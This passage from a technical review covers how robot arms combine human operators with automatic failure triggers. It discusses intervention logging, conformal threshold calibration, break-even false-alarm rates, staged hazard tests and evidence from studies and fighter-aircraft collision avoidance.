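| Strap catches on the gripper | Sometimes | Backup, but late | Main | – | Backup | Hold before the lift and ask |
| Boxes lean into the arm's path | If looking | – | Backup | – | Main | Hold and ask |
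| Worker reaches under the arm | – | Main | – | – | – | Stop until restart on site |
| Camera picture freezes | Sometimes | Backup | – | – | Main | Stop, keep hold |

Sensor limits are the main trigger for seven of the eleven hazards, so the team should build them first. Five of those seven hazards have no backup trigger. For these, the controller should stop the robot if a sensor reading is missing or implausible.

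The entries are design judgements for an imaginary arm. A team should mark a cell as covered only after a test shows that the trigger fires early enough for its response to work.

### A second operator on the floor

*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a combined gate in which two people supervise twelve robots. A floor operator monitors the robots on site, resets their scenes and can halt any of them from a portable keyboard. A remote operator with a virtual-reality headset then steers the halted robot. A two-billion-parameter vision-language model also predicts when a human needs to take over, and can halt the robot itself. After either kind of halt, the robot deletes its old plan and waits until the headset is connected.

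A floor operator would help the packing arm too, since they could see cartons outside the camera views and remove a caught strap. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) notes that remote operators can't do physical jobs such as moving a cable off the floor. Local operators can do these jobs quickly, but frequent calls interrupt their own work. The paper's method assigns each failure according to the operators' abilities, past performance and workload.

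The automatic trigger in *HELP* depends partly on the floor operator's judgement. Its positive training examples are the moments when the operator ordered a takeover, and its negative examples come from normal running. It is therefore likely to miss the kinds of hazard that the operator doesn't recognise. It can still help when the operator is looking at one of the other eleven robots.

After one or two rounds of training, success rates on four laboratory tasks rose from 20–55% to 80–95%. Spilled liquid and dropped containers counted as failures. These figures reflect the whole system, including how it selects training data, so they don't measure how many hazards the automatic trigger caught.

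*HELP* locks a robot while the floor operator resets its scene, but it gives takeover priority over reset. For the warehouse packing arm, that order should be reversed so that no takeover signal can release the arm while someone is reaching into the box.

### Alerts that learn when help is useful

In a November 2026 study, Jiang and colleagues trained a robot to call its operator, using 134 simulated exploration runs. Its network predicts how much progress the robot would make alone and how much an intervention would help.

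Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot outdoors while checking the labels it gave to objects. Each person did three ten-minute sessions, one for each kind of alert.

| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to an intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
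| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

These are good results for people whose attention is divided, although most participants were novices. Trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the conditions.

The method could backfire with hazards the operator cannot see. Suppose the packing arm sends a general alert about a tight grip, and the operator sees nothing wrong and does nothing. The arm then packs the bulb, even if it is cracked. The training rule counts progress after an unanswered alert as a sign that the alert was unnecessary, so the arm would learn to stop sending alerts about tight grips. A team should therefore use learned alerts only to request help with the task and keep them separate from the triggers that prevent harm.

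### Logging what started each intervention

For every intervention, the log should record:

- whether the operator or a trigger started it, and which trigger
- the scores and thresholds of all the triggers at that moment, including those that stayed silent
- whether the operator also pressed stop within the next two seconds
- who steered afterwards, and whether the operator overrode the alarm
- the version of the policy, the outcome and any damage found at inspection

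*HELP* depends on part of this record because it trains its automatic trigger with only the takeovers ordered by the floor operator as positive examples. If the trigger's own alarms were included, each false alarm would train it to repeat the mistake.

The log also lets a team adjust the training data. Gao and colleagues note that engineers can select and weight intervention records regardless of who asked for help. Suppose the log holds 1,000 steps of corrections, 950 from after operator takeovers and 50 from after automatic stops. With equal weights, corrections for hazards that the operator missed make up only 5% of the correction data. Giving each of those 50 steps a weight of 6.3 raises that share to 25%.

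The stop itself is a poor training example because it would teach the policy to stand still. Ai and colleagues' system labels each moment as an original demonstration, an active correction, the half-second before a takeover, or autonomous operation. In two simulated tasks, training on only the demonstrations and active corrections gave the highest success rates. The packing arm's team should also remove any correction in which the operator gripped a bulb too hard.

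Recordings of autonomous running can still be useful if engineers select them carefully. Zhai and colleagues used a vision-language model to keep the parts where the robot made progress or recovered from a mistake, and to remove idle periods and the lead-up to failures. In the first round of a task with a refrigerator, corrections alone raised the success rate from 20% to 35%, and adding the selected parts raised it to 45%. The packing arm's team should also use the logged force readings to remove smooth runs that cracked a bulb.

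## Setting thresholds and pricing false alarms

A team can also use the log of every trigger's scores to set thresholds. It has to choose how many false alarms it will accept, then check whether the benefits of acting on the alarms outweigh the drawbacks.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a threshold from runs that went well, so it needs no examples of failure:

1. Let the trigger record scores without stopping the arm, and keep the n runs that succeeded without damage.
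2. Take the highest score from each run.
3. Choose a target false-alarm rate α and sort the n scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

Suppose the packing arm's team has 50 good runs and accepts false alarms in 10% of runs. The threshold's position is 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, which rounds up to the 46th score, counting up from the lowest. If a new good run resembles the other 50, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 51. It causes a false alarm only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5/51, or 9.8%.

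| Target | Threshold with 50 runs | Expected false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46th score | 9.8% |
| 5% | 49th score | 3.9% |
| 2% | 50th score (the highest) | 2.0% |
| 1% | None, because there is no 51st score | Trigger never fires |

A 1% target needs at least 99 runs.

The method uses each run's highest score because a trigger checks the arm many times during a run. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 87% of runs with 200 checks would have at least one false alarm.

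Some scores rise naturally at certain moments, such as when the gripper touches an object. The detector from *SAFE* therefore uses a threshold that changes during the run, as does the one that Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CheckVLA*, built to check whether a robot's actions have their expected effects. The threshold at time t is

δ_t = μ_t + q · σ_t,

where μ_t and σ_t are the mean and standard deviation of the score at that time in good runs. Conformal calibration supplies q, by ranking each run's largest deviation in standard deviations. With q = 3, a moment with a usual score of 0.4 ± 0.1 gets a threshold of 0.7, and a quieter moment with 0.1 ± 0.02 gets 0.16.

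Calibrating each moment separately, as FIPER does with its changing thresholds, is simpler but loses the guarantee for the whole run. When Römer and colleagues replaced these thresholds with a band like the one above, false alarms fell from 35% to 16% of successful runs. That rate is still above their targets of 1% to 10%, probably because the test included unfamiliar conditions.

### What the guarantee leaves out

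The 9.8% is an average over many possible sets of 50 runs, but a team has only one set. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives the exact distribution of the real rate across such sets. For the packing arm's 50 runs, the real rate lies between about 4% and 17% in nine out of ten such sets. The tutorial *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests using about 1,000 examples for most purposes.

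Robot studies often set thresholds from only a few runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) describes a 5% false-alarm target with 19 successful runs per task. The threshold is then the highest score in any of those runs, so a single unusual run can determine it.

The guarantee also doesn't limit how many hazards the trigger misses. A trigger that gave each run a random score would still keep its false alarms near 10%, but it would catch only about 10% of hazards. Liu, Sun and colleagues add that their guarantee covers only the first alarm in a run, not what happens after the robot resumes.

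Finally, new runs have to resemble the calibration runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists several reasons they may not, including worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in what operators do. Retraining the policy is another. Liu, Sun and colleagues calibrated each trained version of their policy separately, on 400 successful runs. The packing arm completes 600 successful runs a day, so its team could do the same in less than a day. During that time, the learned triggers would only record, and the fixed limits would stay active.

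### Calibrating on dangerous runs

A team that can stage a hazard can guarantee a maximum miss rate instead. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) apply the same ranking to unsafe examples in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. They need only about 1/ε unsafe examples to guarantee a miss rate of at most ε.

Suppose the team stages 19 drops of the dummy transformer and sets the threshold so that the lowest-scoring drop just triggers an alarm. A new drop of the same kind is missed only if it scores lower than all 19, and the chance of that is 1 in 20. This method doesn't control the number of false alarms, although Luo and colleagues report rates below 1% in many of their driving and grasping tests.

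The drops have to resemble the ones the trigger will face. To guarantee a conditional catch rate, they would have to be drops that the operator missed. The team should also use each run's highest score up to the last moment when a response would still work, since a higher score after that comes too late to help.

Luo and colleagues warn that misses may come in clusters. This matters little to one driver who rarely faces danger, but much more to a company with a large fleet. For example, a new carton design could cause the trigger to miss dangers on every packing arm in a warehouse at once.

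### After the policy or the task changes

Changing the threshold cannot fix a trigger whose scores no longer rank dangerous runs above safe ones. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) used 434 recorded runs of four vision-language-action models on real robot arms to measure the chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful run of the same task. Guessing would give 0.5. Their failure predictor reached 0.62 on the task it had learned and 0.54 after a switch to another task and policy version.

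Their remedy refits only the predictor's last layer after each run, using whether the run succeeded. After a switch, this raised the figure to 0.66. It gave no benefit in the first ten runs but had a clear lead by runs 21 to 30. A retrained packing arm would therefore still need other protection during its first shifts.

Jadhav and colleagues also adjust the threshold, but only after successful runs, since only those can contain a false alarm. With a 10% target and a step size of 0.05, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a successful run without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. One false alarm and nine successful runs without an alarm cancel out, which holds the false alarm rate at 10%. In simulation, the rate was 8–9% overall, but 19–37% when the lighting and the objects changed together.

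This rule suits a trigger that monitors the arm without stopping it, because once the arm is stopped, nobody learns whether the run would have succeeded. The rule is also dangerous for setting a safety limit. If a new policy squeezed bulbs harder but still delivered them, each alarm would count as false, and the threshold would rise until alarms became rare.

Another approach is to prepare for changes in advance. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to the calibration data. This made detection more reliable under new conditions, both in simulation and on a real arm. They do not assume that the altered runs match those the robot will meet, so this approach does not restore the formal guarantee.

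### Alarms that come too late

A correct alarm is useless if it comes too late for any response to work. In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) measured this deadline for an arm that carries a box on a flat tray at full speed. They replayed each failing run with an emergency stop at different moments, halving the search interval each time, until they found the last moment at which a stop kept the box on the tray. They did this on a real arm as well as in simulation.

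The packing arm's team could do the same with its dummy transformer. If the load falls after 2 seconds and the team wants to know the deadline to within a thirtieth of a second, it has 60 moments to search, which takes about six replays.

Shangguan and colleagues count an alarm after the deadline as an error. On 254 real runs, about 94% of their detector's alarms were correct and in time. They also used the detector's score to slow the arm instead of stopping it. In one example, the arm would have dropped the box 0.86 seconds into a movement planned to take 1.2 seconds. With its speed tied to the score, the arm finished safely in 1.3 seconds, whereas moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds.

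The deadline depends on the response as well as on the robot's situation. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested this by saving the complete state of a simulated robot at regular points in each run, then restoring each saved state several times to try two responses. In one, the policy continued. In the other, the arm paused, lowered and released anything it was holding, backed away and then let the policy resume. The study covered 1,562 runs by two VLAs, 262 of which failed, and 128,340 restarts.

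A state counts as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success from it is at least 50%. In the main test of OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA, 66 runs failed. Only 14 of them contained a recoverable state if the policy simply continued, but 34 did if the robot could also make a scripted retreat. The last such state typically came at step 44 of 220 in the first case and step 64 in the second. With one deliberately weakened policy, however, retreating instead of continuing reduced the number of failed runs with a recoverable state from 51 to 41 out of 87.

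When the policy continued, every trigger in the study sounded after the last recoverable state in more than half of the failures where the comparison was possible. That state often came so early that a randomly timed alarm was also late in about 73% of cases with OpenVLA-OFT. A team that measures how often its alarms are late should therefore compare that rate with the rate for randomly timed alarms.

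### The break-even false-alarm rate

Even an alarm that comes in time may cost more than it saves. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate this for the simplest response, which is to stop, reset the scene and start again. They measure all costs in resets. Let

- p be the share of runs that fail
- d the share of failures that trigger an alarm
- f the share of successful runs with a false alarm
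- c the cost of one time step
- C the expected cost of completing a task if nobody ever intervenes.

A failed run needs a reset with or without the alarm, so an early stop saves only the remaining time. If failures last T_f steps and the alarm comes at step t_d, the average saving per run is

p · d · c · (T_f − t_d).

A false alarm costs one reset and a fresh attempt, less the time that the interrupted run would still have taken. If that run would have finished at step T_s and the alarm comes at step t_fa, the average cost per run is

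(1 − p) · f · [1 + C − c · (T_s − t_fa)].

Setting the two equal gives the break-even rate:

f\* = p/(1 − p) · d · c · (T_f − t_d) / [1 + C − c · (T_s − t_fa)].

The alarm is worth using only if its actual false-alarm rate is below f\*. The worksheet below is for a trigger that fires when the gripper has made no progress for too long. Its threshold was meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Quantity | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
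|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that fail, p | 0.1372 | 0.1143 |
| Share of failures with an alarm, d | 0.879 | 0.519 |
| Length of a failed run, T_f | 220 steps | 220 steps |
| Average alarm in a failed run, t_d | step 133.0 | step 129.3 |
| Average false alarm, t_fa | step 61.9 | step 62.7 |
| Natural length of the falsely stopped runs, T_s | 116.00 steps | 128.87 steps |
| Median length of a successful run | 97 steps | 112 steps |
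| Cost without intervention, C | 0.2972 resets | 0.2551 resets |
| **Break-even false-alarm rate, f\*** | **1.01%** | **0.45%** |
| **Real false-alarm rate, f** | **7.25%** | **7.04%** |

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues assume that a median successful run costs a tenth of a reset. For OpenVLA-OFT, c is therefore 0.1/97 = 0.00103. The saving per caught failure is 0.00103 × 87 = 0.090 resets, and the cost per false alarm is 1 + 0.297 − 0.056 = 1.241. Then

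f\* = 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.090 / 1.241 = 1.01%.

The real rate was seven times higher, so using the trigger added 0.08 resets' worth of work to each completed task. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would be worth using only if it raised false alarms in no more than about 3% of OpenVLA-OFT's successful runs.

The break-even rate falls as the policy improves, because there are fewer failures to catch. If OpenVLA-OFT failed in 1% of runs and the other inputs stayed the same, the rate would be about 0.06%. A team needs to recalculate it after each round of training.

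### Good detection scores and poor decisions

Teams usually choose triggers by their detection scores. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues applied five common measures of detection and timing to 15 combinations of a trigger and a test set. The trigger passed in 61 of the 75 resulting assessments, but stopping and resetting did not lead to smaller losses than never intervening in any of the 15 combinations. The contrast is striking, although the 75 assessments overlap and so are not independent tests.

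Thresholds did not transfer to new tasks. A detector modelled on the one from *SAFE* ranked failures well, but on tasks held out of its training, its false-alarm rate averaged 26.5% against a target of 5%.

Another reason was that run length inflated the detection scores. Every failure in the study was a timeout at step 220, while successful runs ended earlier, so a score that only counted steps separated failures from successes perfectly. When the researchers considered only the early part of each run, the no-progress trigger's score fell from 0.98 to 0.64, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A team should compare any detector with a step count over the same part of the run.

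When an alarm started the scripted retreat instead of a reset, the added cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13, but no trigger clearly beat never intervening in the main tests. Setting thresholds to minimise cost did not help much either, since in five of eight configurations the chosen threshold never triggered an alarm on new runs. Stopping saved money more often where failures were common. With weakened policies, the *SAFE*-style detector did so in three of six tests.

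A repair that causes little disruption can also help a strong policy. When the detector from Liu, Sun and colleagues fires, the policy rewrites the rest of its current plan while the robot keeps moving. In simulated household tasks without staged disturbances, this raised the success rate from 61.4% to 68.9%, but it spoiled 2.7% of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

*RESCUE* provides strong evidence against stopping a robot merely to save time, but much weaker evidence about safety. All the runs were simulated and the costs were assumed, although the no-progress trigger still lost money when the researchers varied the price of time tenfold. Most importantly, a robot that fumbles until time runs out hurts nobody, and the calculation assigns no cost to harm.

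### Adding the cost of harm

Harm is easy to add to the formula, although Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues do not do so. Let G be the average harm, in resets, from a failure that no alarm stops, and assume that a stop always averts it. If one failure in ten damages goods worth ten resets, G is 1. Each caught failure now saves G as well as time. A false alarm also becomes more expensive, because the fresh attempt may fail and cause harm. The break-even rate becomes

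f\* = p/(1 − p) · d · [c · (T_f − t_d) + G] / [1 + C + G · p/(1 − p) − c · (T_s − t_fa)].

With the OpenVLA-OFT figures and G = 1, this is 0.159 × 0.879 × 1.090 / 1.400, or about 11%. The last column shows the result if half the stops come too late to prevent the harm.

| Harm per uncaught failure, G | Break-even rate if every stop averts the harm | Break-even rate if half do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
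| 0.6 resets | 7% | 4% |
| 1 reset | 11% | 6% |
| 10 resets | 50% | 25% |

If the average failure did harm worth only 0.6 resets, the trigger that lost money at an actual false-alarm rate of 7.25% would break even. The formula still leaves out harm in runs that succeed, such as a cracked bulb that reaches its box.

For the packing arm, it is simpler to count hazards directly. Let h be the share of runs with a hazard that the operator misses, d the conditional catch rate, G the cost of the harm and k the cost of one interruption. Then the trigger breaks even at

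f\* = h · d · (G − k) / [(1 − h) · k].

Suppose the operator fails to prevent one transformer drop in 2,000 lifts, the trigger catches 80% of these in time, and each drop means an hour of lost work. The table shows the break-even rate for three responses, assuming each response would prevent the drop.

| Response to the alarm | Cost of a false alarm | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the lift | 3 seconds | 48% |
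| Hold and ask the operator | 30 seconds | 4.8% |
| Clear the arm and restart | 5 minutes | 0.4% |

At a false-alarm rate of 4.8%, the arm would pause about 29 times in 600 runs, and the warehouse would lose 14 minutes a day, as much time as the prevented drops would save. The acceptable rate is lower if frequent alarms lead the operator to dismiss them. ThriftyDAgger starts with a limit on how often the robot may call the operator.

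### Thresholds for hard limits and learned triggers

A limit that protects people or fragile goods should be based on what causes the harm, such as the force that breaks the weakest bulb, rather than calibrated on ordinary runs. If the arm squeezed one bulb in five with 9 newtons and most of them survived, a 10% false-alarm target would put the threshold at 9 newtons or more, above the 8-newton limit. When a hard limit fires too often, the team should change the arm's behaviour, for example by closing the gripper more slowly, and not the limit. The team also shouldn't use a break-even calculation to decide whether to switch off a light curtain, because that would mean assigning a monetary value to an injured hand.

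False alarms are a legitimate reason to change the threshold of a safety critic, novelty estimate or failure predictor. The team can calibrate each one on damage-free runs of the current policy, measure its false-alarm rate on later runs, and compare that with the break-even rate for the planned response. If the rate is too high, a milder response is the first thing to try. On the packing arm, a transformer predictor with a 10% false-alarm rate would waste time if it paused every suspect lift. If it slowed those lifts instead, the benefit would easily outweigh the delay, provided that a slower lift prevents the drop.

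## Testing whether the triggers catch what operators miss

The break-even calculation for the packing arm assumed that a trigger catches 80% of the transformer drops the operator misses. A team has to measure this figure, the conditional catch rate, on its own robot, because it can't be calculated from overall detection accuracy. The table gives invented results for three of the packing arm's hazards, each staged 60 times.

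| Hazard | Trigger caught, out of 60 | Operator missed, out of 60 | Operator's misses that the trigger caught | Conditional catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper squeezes a bulb too hard | 57 | 58 | 55 | 95% |
| Transformer held at one end | 48 | 24 | 15 | 63% |
| Boxes lean into the arm's path | 51 | 9 | 3 | 33% |

The trigger for leaning boxes catches 85% of its hazards, and the trigger for transformers catches 80%. But the leaning-box trigger prevents only 3 accidents that the operator would not have prevented, while the transformer trigger prevents 15.

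### Staging hazards and recording both gates

A test can run in six steps:

1. The team stages each hazard on its list many times, using dummy goods, and mixes these runs with a much larger number of ordinary ones.
2. The operator watches through the usual cameras and presses a key whenever they would stop the arm. The key only records the time, so the run continues.
3. The triggers run silently on the same runs. The system logs their alarms but sends nothing to the arm or the operator's screen.
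4. Separate sensors record whether and when harm occurred.
5. The team counts an operator miss whenever the key press came too late to prevent the harm, or never came. It then counts how many of those misses had an alarm early enough for the automatic response to work.
6. The team repeats the test with the operator's stop button and the triggers live.

The light curtain and the force limits that protect people stay on throughout. The team uses a dummy hand to simulate the worker who reaches under the arm.

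Testers need to count results separately for each hazard. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* gives such counts for a simulated robot that picks up a needle. The table shows how often the paper's detector raised an alarm with each of two cameras.

| Staged problem | Fixed camera | Wrist camera |
|---|---|---|
| Needle drops | 12 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
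| Grasp is insecure | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Blood covers the view | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Starting position is unfamiliar | 3 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Nothing is wrong | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

With the fixed camera, the detector caught 44% of the problems overall. That average hides the fact that it never caught an insecure grasp.

Hazards also have to be rare in the test, or the operator will watch more closely than on a normal shift. Every recorded run in the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues contained a planted failure, which suits a study of how people decide but probably overstates how often a tired operator would notice a failure. If the packing arm's team stages a hazard in one run out of 50, 60 hazards take 3,000 runs, or five days of work for one arm.

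Replaying recordings saves some of this time. As in the tunnel study, a team can show one recording of a slipping transformer to ten operators. This shows how much operators differ, but it counts as only one trial of the trigger, because the trigger gives the same output every time the recording is played.

The silent key in step 2 has a precedent in *AGRO-SUVIDE* (2026), which describes a surgical robot that removes fragments of tissue. A human observer saw only the camera stream that the robot's monitor received, and pressed a key each time the robot finished one step and should start the next. Over 30 removals, the monitor's timing differed from the observer's by 221 milliseconds on average. These were routine transitions, but the same method can time responses to hazards. Because pressing the key has no consequences, operators may press it more readily than they would stop a working arm.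 Their key presses in ordinary runs show how large this effect is.

The harm labels must not come from the operator, because a hazard the operator overlooks would be labeled safe. Operators' corrections are also noisy. In the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, the human's action had a higher estimated value than the robot's in only 52–70% of corrections. The labels shouldn't come from the trigger's own sensor either, because a fingertip sensor that has drifted would miss a crushing grip and record it as safe. A second force sensor inside the dummy bulb would expose the error.

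The silent runs can't show whether a stop would have prevented the harm, and Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that good detection scores don't show this either. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a useful design for the live step. The researchers planted faults in a VLA's runs and ran each task from the same ten starting states, with and without a protective stop at the alarm. Without the stop, 83 of the 180 faulty runs left the set of safe states. A team needs a baseline like this to know how many of its stops were necessary.

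The live results also need to be recorded carefully, because one intervention can count as a safety measure, training data and evidence of the robot's autonomy at once. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out this overlap and recommends that reports state what triggered an intervention, who had the authority to respond and how quickly that person could act. It also notes that a late intervention may rescue an object without preventing a dangerous contact. If the packing arm stops after its transformer has hit the post, the test should count a miss, even if the transformer reaches its box undamaged.

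### How many trials are enough

A trigger that catches every hazard in a small test may still miss some in use. If its true miss rate is m, it catches all of n independent hazards with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the test can't rule out at 95% confidence:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

With no misses in 60 trials, the true miss rate could still be 5%. The table also lists the limits for one and three misses.

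| Trials | No misses | One miss | Three misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% | 34.4% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 12.4% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |

Only hazards that the operator missed count as trials for the conditional catch rate. The operator misses nearly every tight grip on a bulb, so 60 staged grips are almost enough for the 60-trial row. But if the operator misses only 15% of leaning stacks, the team has to stage about 400 stacks to get 60 misses. In the invented results above, the trigger caught 3 of the 9 stacks that the operator missed, which is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 7% to 70%.

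Published tests on real robots are often small. *RoboMonitor* (2026) describes a monitor that detected 15 of 18 failures while a robot packed reels, and 13 of the 15 attempted recoveries succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is 59% to 96%. The monitor started no unnecessary recoveries in 40 trials, which is a good result, but the true rate could still be as high as 7%. At that rate, 600 runs a day on a packing arm would include about 40 unnecessary interruptions.

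The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real hazards. Sixty drops of the same dummy from the same grip provide much less evidence than 60 independent trials, so the team should vary the product, the grip, the lighting and the operator. Running more trials will not show whether the triggers catch hazards that are missing from the list.

### A direct comparison in simulated driving

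In 2009, Chernova and Veloso compared automatic requests, human corrections and the two combined. Their simulated car drove at 60 miles per hour on a busy highway where all the other cars were slower. It couldn't brake, so it had to change lanes to avoid them.

After training, each version of the car drove 1,000 time steps on a test road. Collision time is the share of those steps it spent touching another car.

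| How the demonstrations were chosen | Demonstrations | Collision time |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher guessed what the car needed to learn | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Car asked, using one fixed confidence threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Car asked, using several adjustable thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher corrected the car's mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| Car asked (adjustable thresholds) and teacher corrected | 703 | 0% |

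Corrections alone and the combination produced equally good final policies. During training, however, the car had 278 collisions with corrections alone and 188 with the combination. The combination therefore avoided 90 collisions but required 156 extra demonstrations, or fewer than two for each collision avoided.

The requests and corrections were useful at different times. The car's requests produced 83% of all demonstrations in the combined method, mostly in the first few minutes, when almost everything was new. Among the last 100 demonstrations, 73% were the teacher's corrections. By then the car's confidence was high nearly everywhere, including where it still made mistakes, so its own trigger could not detect those mistakes.

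This is good evidence that a person catches what an uncertainty trigger misses, but weaker evidence for the reverse. The teacher's corrections came after each mistake and told the car what it should have done, so they could not prevent the collision in progress. The 90 avoided collisions therefore show the benefit of asking before acting, not of sensing something the teacher couldn't see. The only teacher was one of the two researchers, who slowed the simulation from 5 frames per second to 2 when testing corrections alone, which a warehouse operator can't do when a transformer is falling.

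### Robot studies since then

None of the later robot studies discussed below reports a conditional catch rate. One reason may be that researchers usually treat human and automatic gates as alternatives. Wan and colleagues sort intervention methods by whether a person or a learned model decides when to take over, and ThriftyDAgger's experiments compared its automatic gate with a human gate instead of combining them.

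*Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that predicts the next ten steps of a run and checks them for unfamiliar states and likely failures. The failure check was trained using the moments just before each operator takeover as examples of failure. After the last round of training, the robot and operator together completed 83% of gear assemblies on a real arm when this monitor triggered the requests for help, compared with 70% when ThriftyDAgger did.

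The researchers also tested how well the monitor's alarms matched an operator's takeovers. They divided the number of time steps that both flagged by the number that either flagged. The monitor scored 0.21 to 0.32 on four tasks, and ThriftyDAgger scored 0.04 to 0.20.

A trigger scores lower on this measure if it catches dangers the operator misses. Suppose the packing arm's operator flags 20 time steps. A trigger that flags exactly the same steps scores 20/20 = 1, although it adds nothing. If it also flags 10 more steps, in which the gripper is crushing a bulb, its score falls to 20/30 = 0.67. The experiments used one operator per task, so that person's blind spots affected both the training labels and the test.

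*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach to many tasks with a system called Sirius-Fleet. The system's alarms matched an operator's takeovers in 45% of cases for turning off a tap and 99% for setting up a coffee mug. The mismatches could be false alarms, failures the trigger missed or hazards the operator missed, and the percentages don't distinguish between them.

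In both systems, an alarm prompts the operator to look at the robot and decide whether to take over. A hazard therefore gets through if either the trigger or the operator misses it. If the operator misses 40% of hazards and the trigger independently misses 20%, this arrangement misses 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 52%, while a combined gate, in which either one can stop the robot, misses 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%. Sirius-Fleet also loosens its novelty threshold for tasks in which operators intervene less. This saves labour when the policy has improved, but the threshold also loosens when operators are overlooking a hazard.

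The detector in *ARMADA* compares the policy's internal encoding of a run with every recorded demonstration and raises an alarm when even the closest one is too different. Its balanced accuracy averaged nearly 95% on four real tasks, but in a separate comparison it was only 80% on one of them, hanging a mug on a holder. A run counted as a failure if the robot didn't finish within a time limit, so a run that cracked the mug but hung it in time would have counted as a success.

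The same study compared the whole *ARMADA* system with Sirius, an earlier method in which an operator watches full-time. Over three rounds, the success rate rose more than four times as much with *ARMADA* as with Sirius. But *ARMADA* also returns to an earlier point in the run, and its gains were smaller without this step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the automatic gate.

*ILeSiA* (Vanc, Franzese and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the test described above. Either a supervisor or a camera-based risk estimator can stop its robot arm. The estimator predicts a risk μ and its own uncertainty σ from each picture, and raises an alarm if μ + σ exceeds 0.5. Familiar faults can contribute to an alarm by raising μ, as can unfamiliar pictures by raising σ.

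The researchers staged known faults, such as a missing peg or a door in the wrong position, and new ones, such as a hand or a tangled cable in view. In the illustrated test runs, the arm kept moving after an alarm, as in a silent test. The table compares the estimator's accuracy with that of an ordinary neural network.

| Task | Known faults, estimator | Known faults, ordinary network | New faults, estimator | New faults, ordinary network |
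|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a peg | 91.8% | 90.5% | 84.2% | 39.5% |
| Open a door | 99.3% | 91.5% | 92.3% | 28.2% |
| Place a peg | 94.6% | 93.9% | 73.9% | 52.1% |

These are strong results for a system that learned each task from at most about ten recorded runs. Missing 15 of the 100 new faults is acceptable for a trigger that backs up an operator, but not for one that replaces a light curtain. But the experiment provides little evidence about what operators miss, because Vanc and colleagues made sure the camera showed enough for the supervisor to identify the faults. They leave force sensors and microphones, which could detect what the supervisor can't see, to future work.

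Newer studies have the same gap. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, built a monitor that detects failures and identifies the internal features behind each alarm. With π0.5, it scored 0.991 for separating failed from successful runs, where 1 is perfect. But a run counted as failed if the robot never reached the last stage of its task, so the score doesn't show which failures an operator would have missed. *Reward-DAgger* uses 200 simulated runs for each of four tasks and scores its gate by balanced accuracy and average alarm time, neither of which involves an operator's decisions.

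A team could get the missing figure from experiments like these with little extra work. The researchers already record the runs and the alarms, so they would only need to log an operator's key presses, include hazards that the camera doesn't show, and add a sensor that detects the harm.

### Evidence from aircraft, surgery and cars

Fighter aircraft provide the best evidence that an automatic trigger can catch what a skilled operator misses. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital map of the terrain. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the system starts an automatic recovery at the last instant before a collision becomes unavoidable. The pilot can override it. Pilots fly into the ground because they lose consciousness in hard turns or become disoriented, distracted, overloaded or fixated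 on a target. In all these cases the pilot can't respond or doesn't know a response is needed.

Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure. If those were independent trials, the failure rate would be below 0.2% at 95% confidence. The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Two other F-16 pilots died in collisions with the ground or sea in the last two months of 2014. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, had counted 10 pilots and 9 aircraft saved by May 2020, according to Defence Blog. An early forecast in DefenceTalk was that the system would save 10 people over the F-16's remaining life.

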